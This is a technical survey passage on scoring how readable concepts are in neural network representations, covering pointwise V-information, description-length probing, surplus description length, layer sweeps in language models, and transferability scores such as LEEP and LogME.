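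Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, broke the measure down into individual examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the labeled data as usual, which gives $g'$, and a second copy on the same labels with every input blank, which gives $g$. The pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information (PVI) of an example is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

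For a balanced yes-or-no concept, the first term is 1 bit. If $g'$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is about 0.85 bits. If it gives 0.1, the PVI is about −2.3 bits, and the prediction would have been better without the input. The average PVI over the distribution is the $\mathcal{V}$-information, which can't be negative even though the PVI of a single example can.

BERT's predictions started to go wrong at a PVI of around 0.5 bits on all three datasets, even though the datasets had different labels. The researchers judged some of the ten lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, to be mislabeled, including "Cynthia chewed.", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical. PVI estimates from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and between 0.40 and 0.65 on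 CoLA, which contained less usable information for BERT.

Usable information can also come from a shortcut. In a hate-speech dataset, the posts held 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT, and 50 potentially offensive words alone accounted for 0.490 bits. A conditional version of the measure subtracts what another variable already provides. Given a post's sentiment, those words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment explained almost none of their value. Someone measuring salience could use this calculation to check how much a student's activations reveal about an answer's correctness beyond what its length reveals.

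Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights, so their estimates measure how hard a dataset is for BERT after training, not what can be read from a frozen model. The estimates also depend on when training stops. After ten epochs on SNLI, usable information was at its lowest for every model while test accuracy had barely fallen, because overfitted models assign lower probability to correct answers before they start getting them wrong. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) applies PVI to few-shot prompting. It interprets a high PVI as a sign that the model represents the input well, which is close to a per-example definition of salience.

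### Description length

Around the same time, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes how hard the labels are to learn from the representations. They imagine that Alice has a list of representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

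An optimal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome that has probability $p$. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label costs 0.15 bits, and if the probe gives it 0.5, the label costs a full bit. Good predictions make short messages. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of getting it to him. The online code handles this without ever sending the probe's weights:

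1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe architecture, a random seed, a training algorithm and a list of block endpoints $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with a uniform code, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ classes.
3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels. They use the same seed and algorithm, so they end up with identical probes, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block.
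4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has every label.

If $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length in bits is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Sending all the labels with the uniform code would take $n \log_2 K$ bits, and the compression ratio is that number divided by the actual code length. If a probe predicts well after only a few examples, most of the labels take few bits to send.

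Suppose we have 1,000 labels for each of two balanced yes-or-no concepts, split into blocks that end at labels 10, 100 and 1,000. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each. A probe trained on those 10 encodes the next 90, and a probe trained on the first 100 encodes the last 900. Concept A takes an average of 0.4 bits per label in the second block and 0.3 in the third, while concept B takes 0.95 and 0.6.

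| Labels | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 bits | 10 × 1 = 10 bits |
| 11 to 100 | 90 × 0.4 = 36 bits | 90 × 0.95 = 85.5 bits |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 × 0.3 = 270 bits | 900 × 0.6 = 540 bits |
| Total | 316 bits | 635.5 bits |
| Compression ratio | 3.16 | 1.57 |

Probes trained on all 1,000 labels could still be equally accurate on the two concepts. The code never uses such a probe, because all the labels have been sent by the time it could be trained. If both final probes fit the data at 0.25 bits a label, or 250 bits in total, the remaining codelength would be 66 bits for concept A and 385.5 bits for concept B. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the bits needed to describe the model.

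They also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution for the weights, and the total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights relative to that prior, plus the number needed to describe the labels given the weights. Minimizing this total removes units that add more bits to the description of the weights than they save in describing the labels. This code requires a different kind of probe and training loss, while the online code works with ordinary probes.

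### Cases that accuracy did not separate

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random control. The clearest case was ELMo's word embeddings, the layer below the two LSTMs. An MLP probe got 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control, so the random labels seemed easier to extract when judged by accuracy. The online code needed 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones, compression ratios of 29.5 and 16.9. The variational code gave a similar gap and shrank the probe's second and third layers to 33 and 49 units for the real task, but only to 214 and 137 for the control.

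They repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, and higher for the real labels only when the probe had 50 hidden units. Codelength was shorter for the real labels in all ten, and the online code for the real task varied only between 163,000 and 173,000 bits. Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the random seed. With one seed, the first LSTM layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another the second had higher accuracy (97.48% to 97.38%). The codelengths of the two layers stayed well separated across seeds.

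Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. On a second part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer reached 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights, and the online codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits, respectively. Across seven tasks, the trained layer had the shorter code in every comparison except one. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer took 56,800 bits with trained weights and 54,300 with random ones.

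Description length and selectivity sometimes rank layers differently. On the original part-of-speech task, the first LSTM layer had the shorter online code, 96,000 bits against 115,000 for the second, but Hewitt and Liang had found the second layer more selective. The rankings can differ because description length measures how hard the tags are to learn by any means, including from the identity of the word, while selectivity penalizes a layer from which words are easy to identify.

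The length of the online code depends on which examples come first, a weakness that matters most when labels are few. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues did not use description length to estimate a dataset's difficulty. The length also depends on how the data is divided into blocks. With only three blocks, as in the invented example, a probe trained on 100 labels has to encode 90% of the data. Voita and Titov used 11 endpoints, starting at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling each time, so their last block was half of the data.

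### Setting the target instead of the dataset

A further problem with description length is that it depends on how many labels we have. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, made this clear by plotting the loss-data curve. Let $L(n)$ be the average test loss of a probe trained on $n$ labels, averaged over random draws of those labels. Ordinary probe evaluation reads this curve at one value of $n$. Description length, once we average over the order of the examples, is the area under the curve from the first label to the last:

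$$\text{MDL}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i)$$

If two curves cross, the better representation depends on how many labeled examples the probe gets. Whitney and colleagues give an extreme example in which the label is the parity of a hidden subset of $d$ input bits, meaning whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw bits. The noisy copy gives decent predictions immediately, but they never improve. The raw bits are useless at first, but once the probe has somewhat more than $d$ examples, it can solve for the hidden subset and predict perfectly.

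Their proposal is to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as having learned the concept, then measure what it costs to reach it. The surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above the target:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that reaches the target:

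$$\varepsilon\text{SC}(\varepsilon) = \min\{\, n : L(n) \leq \varepsilon \,\}$$

Once the probe has reached the target, extra labels change neither number, but ordinary description length keeps growing with $n$ unless the labels are perfectly predictable.

In the invented example, with a target of 0.3 bits and a constant loss within each block, concept A's surplus is 10 × 0.7 bits in the first block, 90 × 0.1 in the second and nothing in the third, for a total of 16 bits. Its sample complexity is at most 100 labels. Concept B's surplus is 7 + 58.5 + 270 = 335.5 bits by the end of the third block, where its loss is still twice the target, so its true surplus is likely to be higher and its sample complexity is more than 100 labels. Total codelength was only about twice as large for B as for A, mostly because both totals include the 0.3 bits per label that the target allows.

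Whitney and colleagues then measured ELMo's three layers on part-of-speech tagging, with a target of 0.1 nats per word. Layer 0 is the word embeddings. The lengths in this table are also in nats, and ">" means the probe had not reached the target when the labels ran out.

| Measure | Labels available | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
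| Description length | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | 461 | >478 | >528 | >561 |
| Surplus description length | 474,838 | >40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | 461 | >461 | >461 | >461 |
| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | 474,838 | >474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Description length ranks the word embeddings first with 461 labels and last with 474,838. With 461 labels, the new measures give only lower bounds, so they don't rank the layers. This is correct because every layer's test loss is still at least seven times the target.

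Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both measures still depend on the probing algorithm, including its architecture and hyperparameters, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work. Both measures are also infinite if the target loss is below the lowest that any predictor could reach. For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs of the whole dataset and using its test loss as the target. For weak-to-strong experiments, the loss of the student that sets the strong ceiling would be a natural target, but computing it takes a full set of correct labels.

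### What each measure would count as salient

| Measure | A concept is salient if | What the result depends on | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | a probe predicts it well | probe capacity, number of training labels | a training set and a test set |
| Selectivity | the probe predicts it much better than random labels | probe capacity, design of the control | the same, since control labels are free |
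| $\mathcal{V}$-information | the best probe in the family recovers most of its bits | the family; the estimate also depends on dataset size | enough to get near the best probe, plus a test set |
| Description length | its labels compress well | probe, blocks, order and number of labels | any number, with each block used first to test and then to train |
| Surplus description length | few extra bits are needed to reach the target | probe, target | enough to reach the target, plus a test set |
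| $\varepsilon$ sample complexity | few labels are needed to reach the target | probe, target | enough to reach the target, plus a test set |

The last row is closest to the idea that labels only have to point at a concept the student already has, and it is the easiest to explain to someone paying for labels. Description length makes the best use of a small label budget because it needs no separate test set. However, Voita and Titov's standard probes used a development set of 40,117 labeled words to decide when to stop training, and the codelength doesn't include those labels.

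Measuring sample complexity takes few labels when the concept is salient. If ten labels are enough to reach the target accuracy, a developer needs ten for training, several times that to average over different draws, and perhaps 100 more to check the result. With 100 test labels, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the concept isn't salient, the same procedure can use up every available label and give only a lower bound on the sample complexity. The developer can't use the weak supervisor's labels instead, because the procedure would then measure how easily the student can predict the supervisor, including its mistakes.

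## Where in the network, and at what size, concepts become linearly readable

A language model computes many representations of each input, while description length, sample complexity and the other probing measures each score one representation at a time. A transformer is a stack of layers (the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32), and each layer produces a new vector for every token. A concept may be easy to read at layer 16 and hard to read at layer 32, so a salience score applies only to the layer and token position we probe.

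The 2016 paper that introduced linear probes attached one to every layer of image classifiers and found that probe accuracy rose with depth. We should expect this from a network trained for a single classification task, because its last step is a linear classifier for that task, and training pushes the layers below to make the classes linearly separable. A language model's last layer has to support predicting the next token, so we have little reason to expect it to be the best place to read whether a statement is true.

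### How a layer sweep works

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, ran a typical layer sweep on nine open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. They recorded a vector for each text at every layer. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the vectors from 80% of the examples and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. This gives one curve of accuracy against depth for each pair of model and dataset.

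The table shows points on five of these curves for Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers. Cities, from Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study of how models represent truth, contains statements about which country a city is in. IMDb is the movie-review set. Counterfact contains factual statements that are harder for models to judge, and StrategyQA contains questions that take several unstated steps to answer. In Coinflip, a coin starts heads up, several named people flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up.

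| Depth | Cities | IMDb | Counterfact | StrategyQA | Coinflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 59.0% | 73.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 69.0% |
| 25% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 69.6% | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 93.2% | 83.5% | 65.8% | 76.5% |
| 67% | 100% | 92.2% | 81.4% | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| 83% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 77.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| Last layer | 95.0% | 93.8% | 72.9% | 60.4% | 57.0% |

Jin and colleagues use the term "concept depth" for the pattern that simple concepts become readable in early layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. Sentiment is almost fully readable a quarter of the way through the network and stays readable to the end. The label in Coinflip depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so the model has to compute it. In Gemma-7B, a linear probe for this label gets 88% at two-thirds depth but only 57% at the last layer, which is not much better than guessing.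 Probing only the last layer would therefore suggest that the model barely represents the answer.

Accuracy alone can mislead here too. Jin and colleagues list CommonClaim, a set of statements labeled by whether they are commonly known to be true, among the concepts that models grasp in shallow layers, because its accuracy curve is flat. For LLaMA-13B, accuracy is 74.1% at the first layer and 75.8% at half depth. But the F1 score, which is near zero when a probe finds almost no positive examples, rises from 0.034 to 0.515 between those layers. The first-layer probe reached 74.1% accuracy by giving nearly every statement the same label.

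A sweep also has to fix a token position. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, average the vectors of all the text's tokens, while Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, read only the last token. Donnelly and Roegiest's test with one added word showed that this choice matters. The prompt also matters. Jin and colleagues put the question into the input, for example by asking after each review whether it was positive or negative, so their probes measure how readable a concept is once the model has been asked about it. When they put an irrelevant string such as "aaa" before the input, Gemma-2B's curves shifted toward deeper layers, and reducing the weights to 8-bit precision also delayed the rise, so salience scores are comparable only if the prompt and the precision match.

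### Why the last layer often loses

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) tested the same idea on 32 tasks from a standard text-embedding benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking search results. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent-style state instead of attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

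They explain this by compression. Put the vectors for $N$ tokens or texts into the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$, and let $p_i$ be the share of the total that belongs to the $i$-th eigenvalue of $\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Z}^\top$. The entropy of the representation is then

$$S(\mathbf{Z}) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation in a set of representations and high when the variation is spread over many. In Pythia, the entropy of the token representations within a prompt drops sharply in the middle layers, and the drop gets deeper as the models grow from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers have discarded low-level noise but kept what matters about the text, and that the last layer can become too specialized for next-token prediction. Such measures need no labels, and in Pythia-410M they correlated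 strongly with task performance across layers, so they could help a developer choose a layer when labels are scarce. However, they describe the layer as a whole and don't show whether a particular concept is readable there.

They also proposed that training a model to predict the next element in a sequence creates the mid-depth bottleneck. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, rose steadily toward the last layer in four vision transformers trained in other ways, but peaked in the middle of one trained to predict the next image patch. Odonnat and colleagues later weakened this explanation by probing 15 vision models on 18 image datasets and finding that intermediate layers could give the highest accuracy even in models that weren't trained to predict the next patch. The advantage of the best location was larger on datasets that the models found harder (a rank correlation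 of 0.87). When they fine-tuned a model on the new data, its accuracy rose steadily to the last layer. The mismatch between what the model was trained on and what we want to read seems to matter at least as much as the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

### Choosing a layer, and paying for the choice

Odonnat and colleagues also compared layers in nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The gains from changing layers were smaller than Skean and colleagues had reported. Most probing studies use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Reading it at 60% depth instead of at the last layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only the earlier one included clustering,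 which has no trained probe to compensate for a representation poorly suited to the task.

They gained more by also changing what they read within the layer. Each layer normalizes the vector before its attention step and again before its feedforward step. The output of the second normalization at 60% depth beat the last layer's residual stream in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Reading there recovered 86% of the gain available from the best location in each model, while choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39%. Jin and colleagues read the LLaMA models at this second normalization, which may be one reason their middle layers did so well.

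Burns and colleagues found a 10-point gap between linear probes and full fine-tuning, but their probes read the student's final activations. Gaining 2 to 3.5 points by probing a better location would close only part of that gap. For a concept like Coinflip, though, a final-layer score could be 30 points too low. The error is probably largest for concepts that the model has to work out, which are also the ones for which a developer is most likely to need weak supervision.

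Labels used to search for the best layer count toward the total that a few-label measure needs. Suppose a model does not represent a concept, and we test 32 probes on 100 balanced examples. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so if their errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average. Probes on neighboring layers make similar errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Odonnat and colleagues call their best-location scores "oracle" gains because finding the best location requires test accuracy at every location. With few labels, it is safer to fix a location in advance, such as 60% depth, or to choose it using other concepts that have plenty of labels.

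### Bigger models

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found linear structure for latitude, longitude and time in large models, and Marks and Tegmark found it for the truth of simple statements. Jin and colleagues later compared model sizes more systematically and found that peak probe accuracy generally rises with size within a model family. On the Cities dataset, for example, probes at half depth reached 93.5% accuracy in Qwen-0.5B and more than 99% in both LLaMA models.

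They also report that larger models tend to reach their plateau at an earlier relative depth. This claim is less secure because their formula gives the last layer at which accuracy is within 3% of the layer before, and on a curve that has flattened out, that is the model's final layer.

The 2026 sweep shows a steady but modest effect of size on newer models. The figures are average accuracies over the 24 tasks.

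| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, second normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 64.2% |

The largest model in a family scores 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than the smallest at the last layer and 3.1 to 3.7 points higher at the better location, so a last-layer probe also understates the benefit of size. Family matters about as much as size. Gemma 3 1B scores 61.1%, the same as Qwen3 8B, which has roughly eight times as many parameters.

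Some concepts are barely more linearly readable in larger models. On CommonClaim, the best accuracy among the listed depths was about 75% for Qwen-0.5B and about 76% for LLaMA-13B. On Coinflip, the larger model did worse at half depth, with LLaMA-13B scoring 82.5% and LLaMA-7B scoring 91.5%. Coinflip has only 500 examples, so each of these scores has a standard error of roughly two to four points, and chance may explain part of the difference. These sweeps don't cover any model above 14 billion parameters, so extending either trend to the largest current models is a guess.

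### Pretraining frequency and the linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes work best if models store concepts as directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that they generally do. It goes back to word vectors from around 2013, in which subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Spain" gave roughly "Madrid". Saunshi and colleagues' argument about next-word probabilities gives one reason to expect linear structure for concepts that affect the next word. Neither the word-vector result nor this argument explains why a model stores some concepts this way and not others.

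Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three models whose pretraining text is public. For each relation they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's vector for the subject (say, Miles Davis) at a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The map is

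$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $W$ records how much each coordinate of $\mathbf{o}$ changes when each coordinate of $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The scale factor $\beta$ corrects a tendency of $W$ to come out too small.

Their main test, causality, uses this map to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. The causality score is the fraction of such edits that work. They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. They repeated both measurements at eight points during OLMo's pretraining.

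Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average subject-object co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality passed 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of the stage of training. After 41 billion tokens, 2% of the total, relations above the threshold were already very likely to have a good linear map. The larger models needed fewer co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

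This is a correlation, and the researchers did not train a model on altered data to check it. Frequent relations may also be simpler or more regular. The thresholds also don't transfer directly to the concepts that matter in weak supervision, because "this answer is correct" is not a pair of words whose co-occurrences one can count, and the researchers did not test non-factual relations. Still, if frequency has a similar effect on abstract concepts, it could help explain why weak supervision works worse for reward modeling than for tasks like sentiment. It would also fit Yao and colleagues' finding that weak-to-strong gains track the emergence of linear representations during pretraining.

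### Concepts that a single direction misses

A model can also be good at a task without a linear map of this kind. With five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Star and constellation names had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues found a similar gap for one other relation, between companies and their products, and could not say how the model recalls these facts. They also cite 2024 work in which recurrent networks tended to learn non-linear representations for some tasks. A probe that looks for a direction could therefore give a low salience score to something the student knows well. However, even without a linear map from star to constellation, a model could still have a direction for whether a statement about stars is true.

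Beaglehole and colleagues tried to handle such cases with a probe that can learn non-linear functions. It fits a flexible predictor to one layer's activations, measures which input directions change its predictions most, stretches the space along those directions, and repeats. The leading directions form a small subspace that represents the concept. They report that 64 labeled prompts can be enough to extract a concept, but their detection benchmarks mostly used thousands.

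They compared this probe with linear ones on Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of hallucinated answers. On question answering, logistic regression on the best single layer reached 92.8% and the non-linear probe 91.6%, so a linear probe was enough. Then they applied the directions learned from question answering to more general hallucinations. Logistic regression fell to 71.0%, while linear regression scored 78.6% and the non-linear probe 82.0%. The same model scored 76.8% when asked directly whether those texts contained hallucinations, so a probe that is very accurate on one kind of text can do worse on another than asking the model.

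Combining layers helped as much as allowing non-linearity. On the general hallucinations, linear regression scored 78.6% with the best single layer and 84.0% when a second regression combined the outputs of the probes at every layer. The concept seems to be spread over several layers, so a score from any one of them misses part of it. But combining layers also gives the probe more parameters to fit. On the smallest benchmark, with 550 training examples in six categories, the linear version fell from 68.6% with one layer to 63.7% with all of them, though this drop is within the noise of a 50-example test set. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a later, 2026 version of *Aggregate and conquer* to justify its assumption about linear subspaces.

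## Scores that forecast fine-tuning success from frozen features, 2019 onward

Probing researchers score a model's activations to find out what the model represents. From 2019, another group of researchers, mostly in computer vision, scored activations to predict which pretrained model would perform best after fine-tuning. Developers can download thousands of pretrained models, no single model is best for every task, and fine-tuning them all takes too much computation. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning an image classifier on aircraft photographs, including the search for good training settings, took 161,000 seconds, or almost two days. Running the same images once through the frozen model took 37 seconds.

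Computing a transferability score takes only one forward pass of the data through each frozen model. Given $M$ candidate models and a labeled dataset for the new task, the score assigns each model a number $S_m$. These numbers should rank the models in the same order as their accuracies $T_m$ after fine-tuning.

### The H-score

One of the earliest scores compares how far apart the classes are with how spread out the data is overall. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe it in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, which they first presented at a 2019 conference. If $f(X)$ is the model's feature vector for an input, shifted to have mean zero, and $Y$ is the label, the H-score is

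$$H(f) = \text{tr}\Big(\text{cov}\big(f(X)\big)^{-1}\, \text{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Y]\big)\Big)$$

The first covariance matrix measures the spread of all the examples, and the second measures the spread of the class averages. With one feature, the score is the variance of the class averages divided by the total variance. With several features, the inverse matrix keeps the score from counting the same information twice.

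As an invented example, suppose a model computes two features for each of six chatbot answers, and the second feature tracks the answer's length.

| Answer | Correct? | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | −30 |
| 4 | no | −4 | 30 |
| 5 | no | 0 | −30 |
| 6 | no | −2 | −30 |

Both features average zero and they are uncorrelated, so we can score them separately and add the results. On feature 1, correct answers average 2 and incorrect answers average −2, so the class averages have a variance of 4. The variance across all six answers is 40/6, or 6.67, and the ratio is 4/6.67, or 0.60. On feature 2, the class averages are 10 and −10, so their variance is 100. The variance across all six answers is 900, and the ratio is 0.11. The H-score is therefore 0.71, and the maximum for a yes-or-no label is 1.

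For yes-or-no labels, the H-score equals the share of the label's variance that the best linear least-squares predictor explains. *PACTran* (2022) criticizes this because people rarely train classifiers with a least-squares objective. The score also measures whether a concept is linearly readable, but not whether it stands out against length. If we divided feature 1 by 100, both of its variances would shrink by the same factor and the H-score would still be 0.71.

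### LEEP

LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction) applies to models that already classify inputs into some set of source classes, such as the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet. It builds on Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, who measured how uncertain the new task's labels remain once we know the old task's labels. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, replaced the old labels with the model's own predictions:

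1. Run each new input $x_i$ through the model and record the probability $\theta(x_i)_z$ that it assigns to each source class $z$.
2. For each source class, compute how the new labels are distributed among the inputs that the model puts there:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_{i} \theta(x_i)_z}$$

3. Use these two quantities to predict the new labels, and take the average log-likelihood:

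$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(\sum_{z} \hat{P}(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

LEEP is never positive, and values closer to zero are better. If the new task is to tell cats from trucks, an ImageNet model puts cat photographs in its cat-breed classes and truck photographs in its vehicle classes. Nearly every source class then corresponds to only one of the two labels, so the score is close to zero. The source classes don't have to mean anything for the new task, as long as the model sorts the new inputs into them consistently.

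### LogME

You and colleagues wanted a score that doesn't need source classes. They put a linear model with weights $w$ on top of the frozen features $F$ and asked how probable the labels are. The best-fitting weights would give an overoptimistic answer, because a linear model with many features can fit almost anything. LogME instead averages over all possible weights, which gives what Bayesian statisticians call the evidence:

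$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\, p(y \mid F, w)\, dw$$

The prior on each weight is a normal distribution with variance $1/\alpha$, and each label is the linear prediction plus normal noise with variance $1/\beta$. The integral then has an exact solution. For $n$ examples and $D$ features, its logarithm is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\, n\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi} + D\log\alpha - \beta\,\lVert y - Fm\rVert^2 - \alpha\,\lVert m\rVert^2 - \log|A| \,\Big]$$

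where $A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F$ and $m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$ is the average of the plausible weights. The squared-error term rewards a good fit. The last two terms penalize large weights and features that give the linear model more freedom than the labels justify. An iterative procedure, which usually needs no more than three rounds, finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximize $\mathcal{L}$. LogME is that maximum divided by $n$. With more than two classes, one computes it separately for each class, using 1 for members and 0 for everything else, and averages the results.

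*Learning to Select Pre-Trained Deep Representations with Bayesian Evidence Framework* (2015) had already used model evidence to choose among image networks. LogME is closely related to description length, because the evidence equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each label given the labels before it. Unlike the H-score, LogME depends on how prominent a concept is, because all the weights share one prior variance. A concept encoded in a feature with small values needs a big weight, so the shared variance has to be large, and the last term then puts a larger penalty on irrelevant features that vary widely, such as length.

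### How researchers check the scores

To validate a score, researchers fine-tune every candidate once and compare the two rankings, usually with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{sgn}(T_i - T_j)\,\text{sgn}(S_i - S_j)$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the model with the higher score is the better one in 75% of pairs. A weighted version, $\tau_w$, gives more importance to the top of the ranking.

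Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on ten ImageNet models and nine image datasets. Its lowest $\tau_w$ was about 0.5, and on most datasets it was 0.7 or 0.8. LogME did better than LEEP on every dataset. On a dataset of textures, LEEP's correlation was negative, because textures have little to do with ImageNet's object categories.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly compared many tasks for one model. They built 200 tasks from CIFAR-100, an image dataset, by drawing between 2 and 100 of its classes. The LEEP score had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.94 with accuracy, both when they re-trained only the final classifier and when they fine-tuned the whole model. When each task had five classes and 50 images per class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.80. They also compared nine models on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, where none of the scores was a good predictor of accuracy after full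 fine-tuning.

In these small-data experiments, the H-score's correlation was close to zero in 11 settings, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it was unreliable. All 11 used a ResNet18 model, which has 512 features, on tasks with at most 360 examples. With more features than examples, a linear predictor can fit any labels perfectly, so the H-score reaches its maximum on every task. The other small-data settings used a model with 64 features, and there the H-score beat LEEP in seven cases out of eight. The number of features therefore probably explains the near-zero correlations, though Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss it. Later versions of the score regularize the covariance matrix to reduce this problem, which would be severe for a language model with 4,096 activations per token if only a few dozen labels were available.

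### The stability critique

By 2022 the published comparisons contradicted each other, with LogME beating LEEP in one paper and losing to it in another. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) investigated this by varying the choices every such comparison makes, which are the pool of candidate models, the target dataset and the measure of success. Its 715,000 experiments are far from independent, because they reuse the same 17 segmentation models and 19 image classifiers in different combinations.

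For each choice, they took pairs of experiments that differed only in that choice and measured how well the two rankings of the scores agreed, where 1 is identical and 0 is no agreement. In semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, agreement was 0.23 when only the target dataset changed, 0.53 when only the measure of success changed and 0.60 when only the pool changed. In image classification, the corresponding figures were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80. Testing a new score on one or two datasets therefore gives only weak evidence of whether it will be best on the next.

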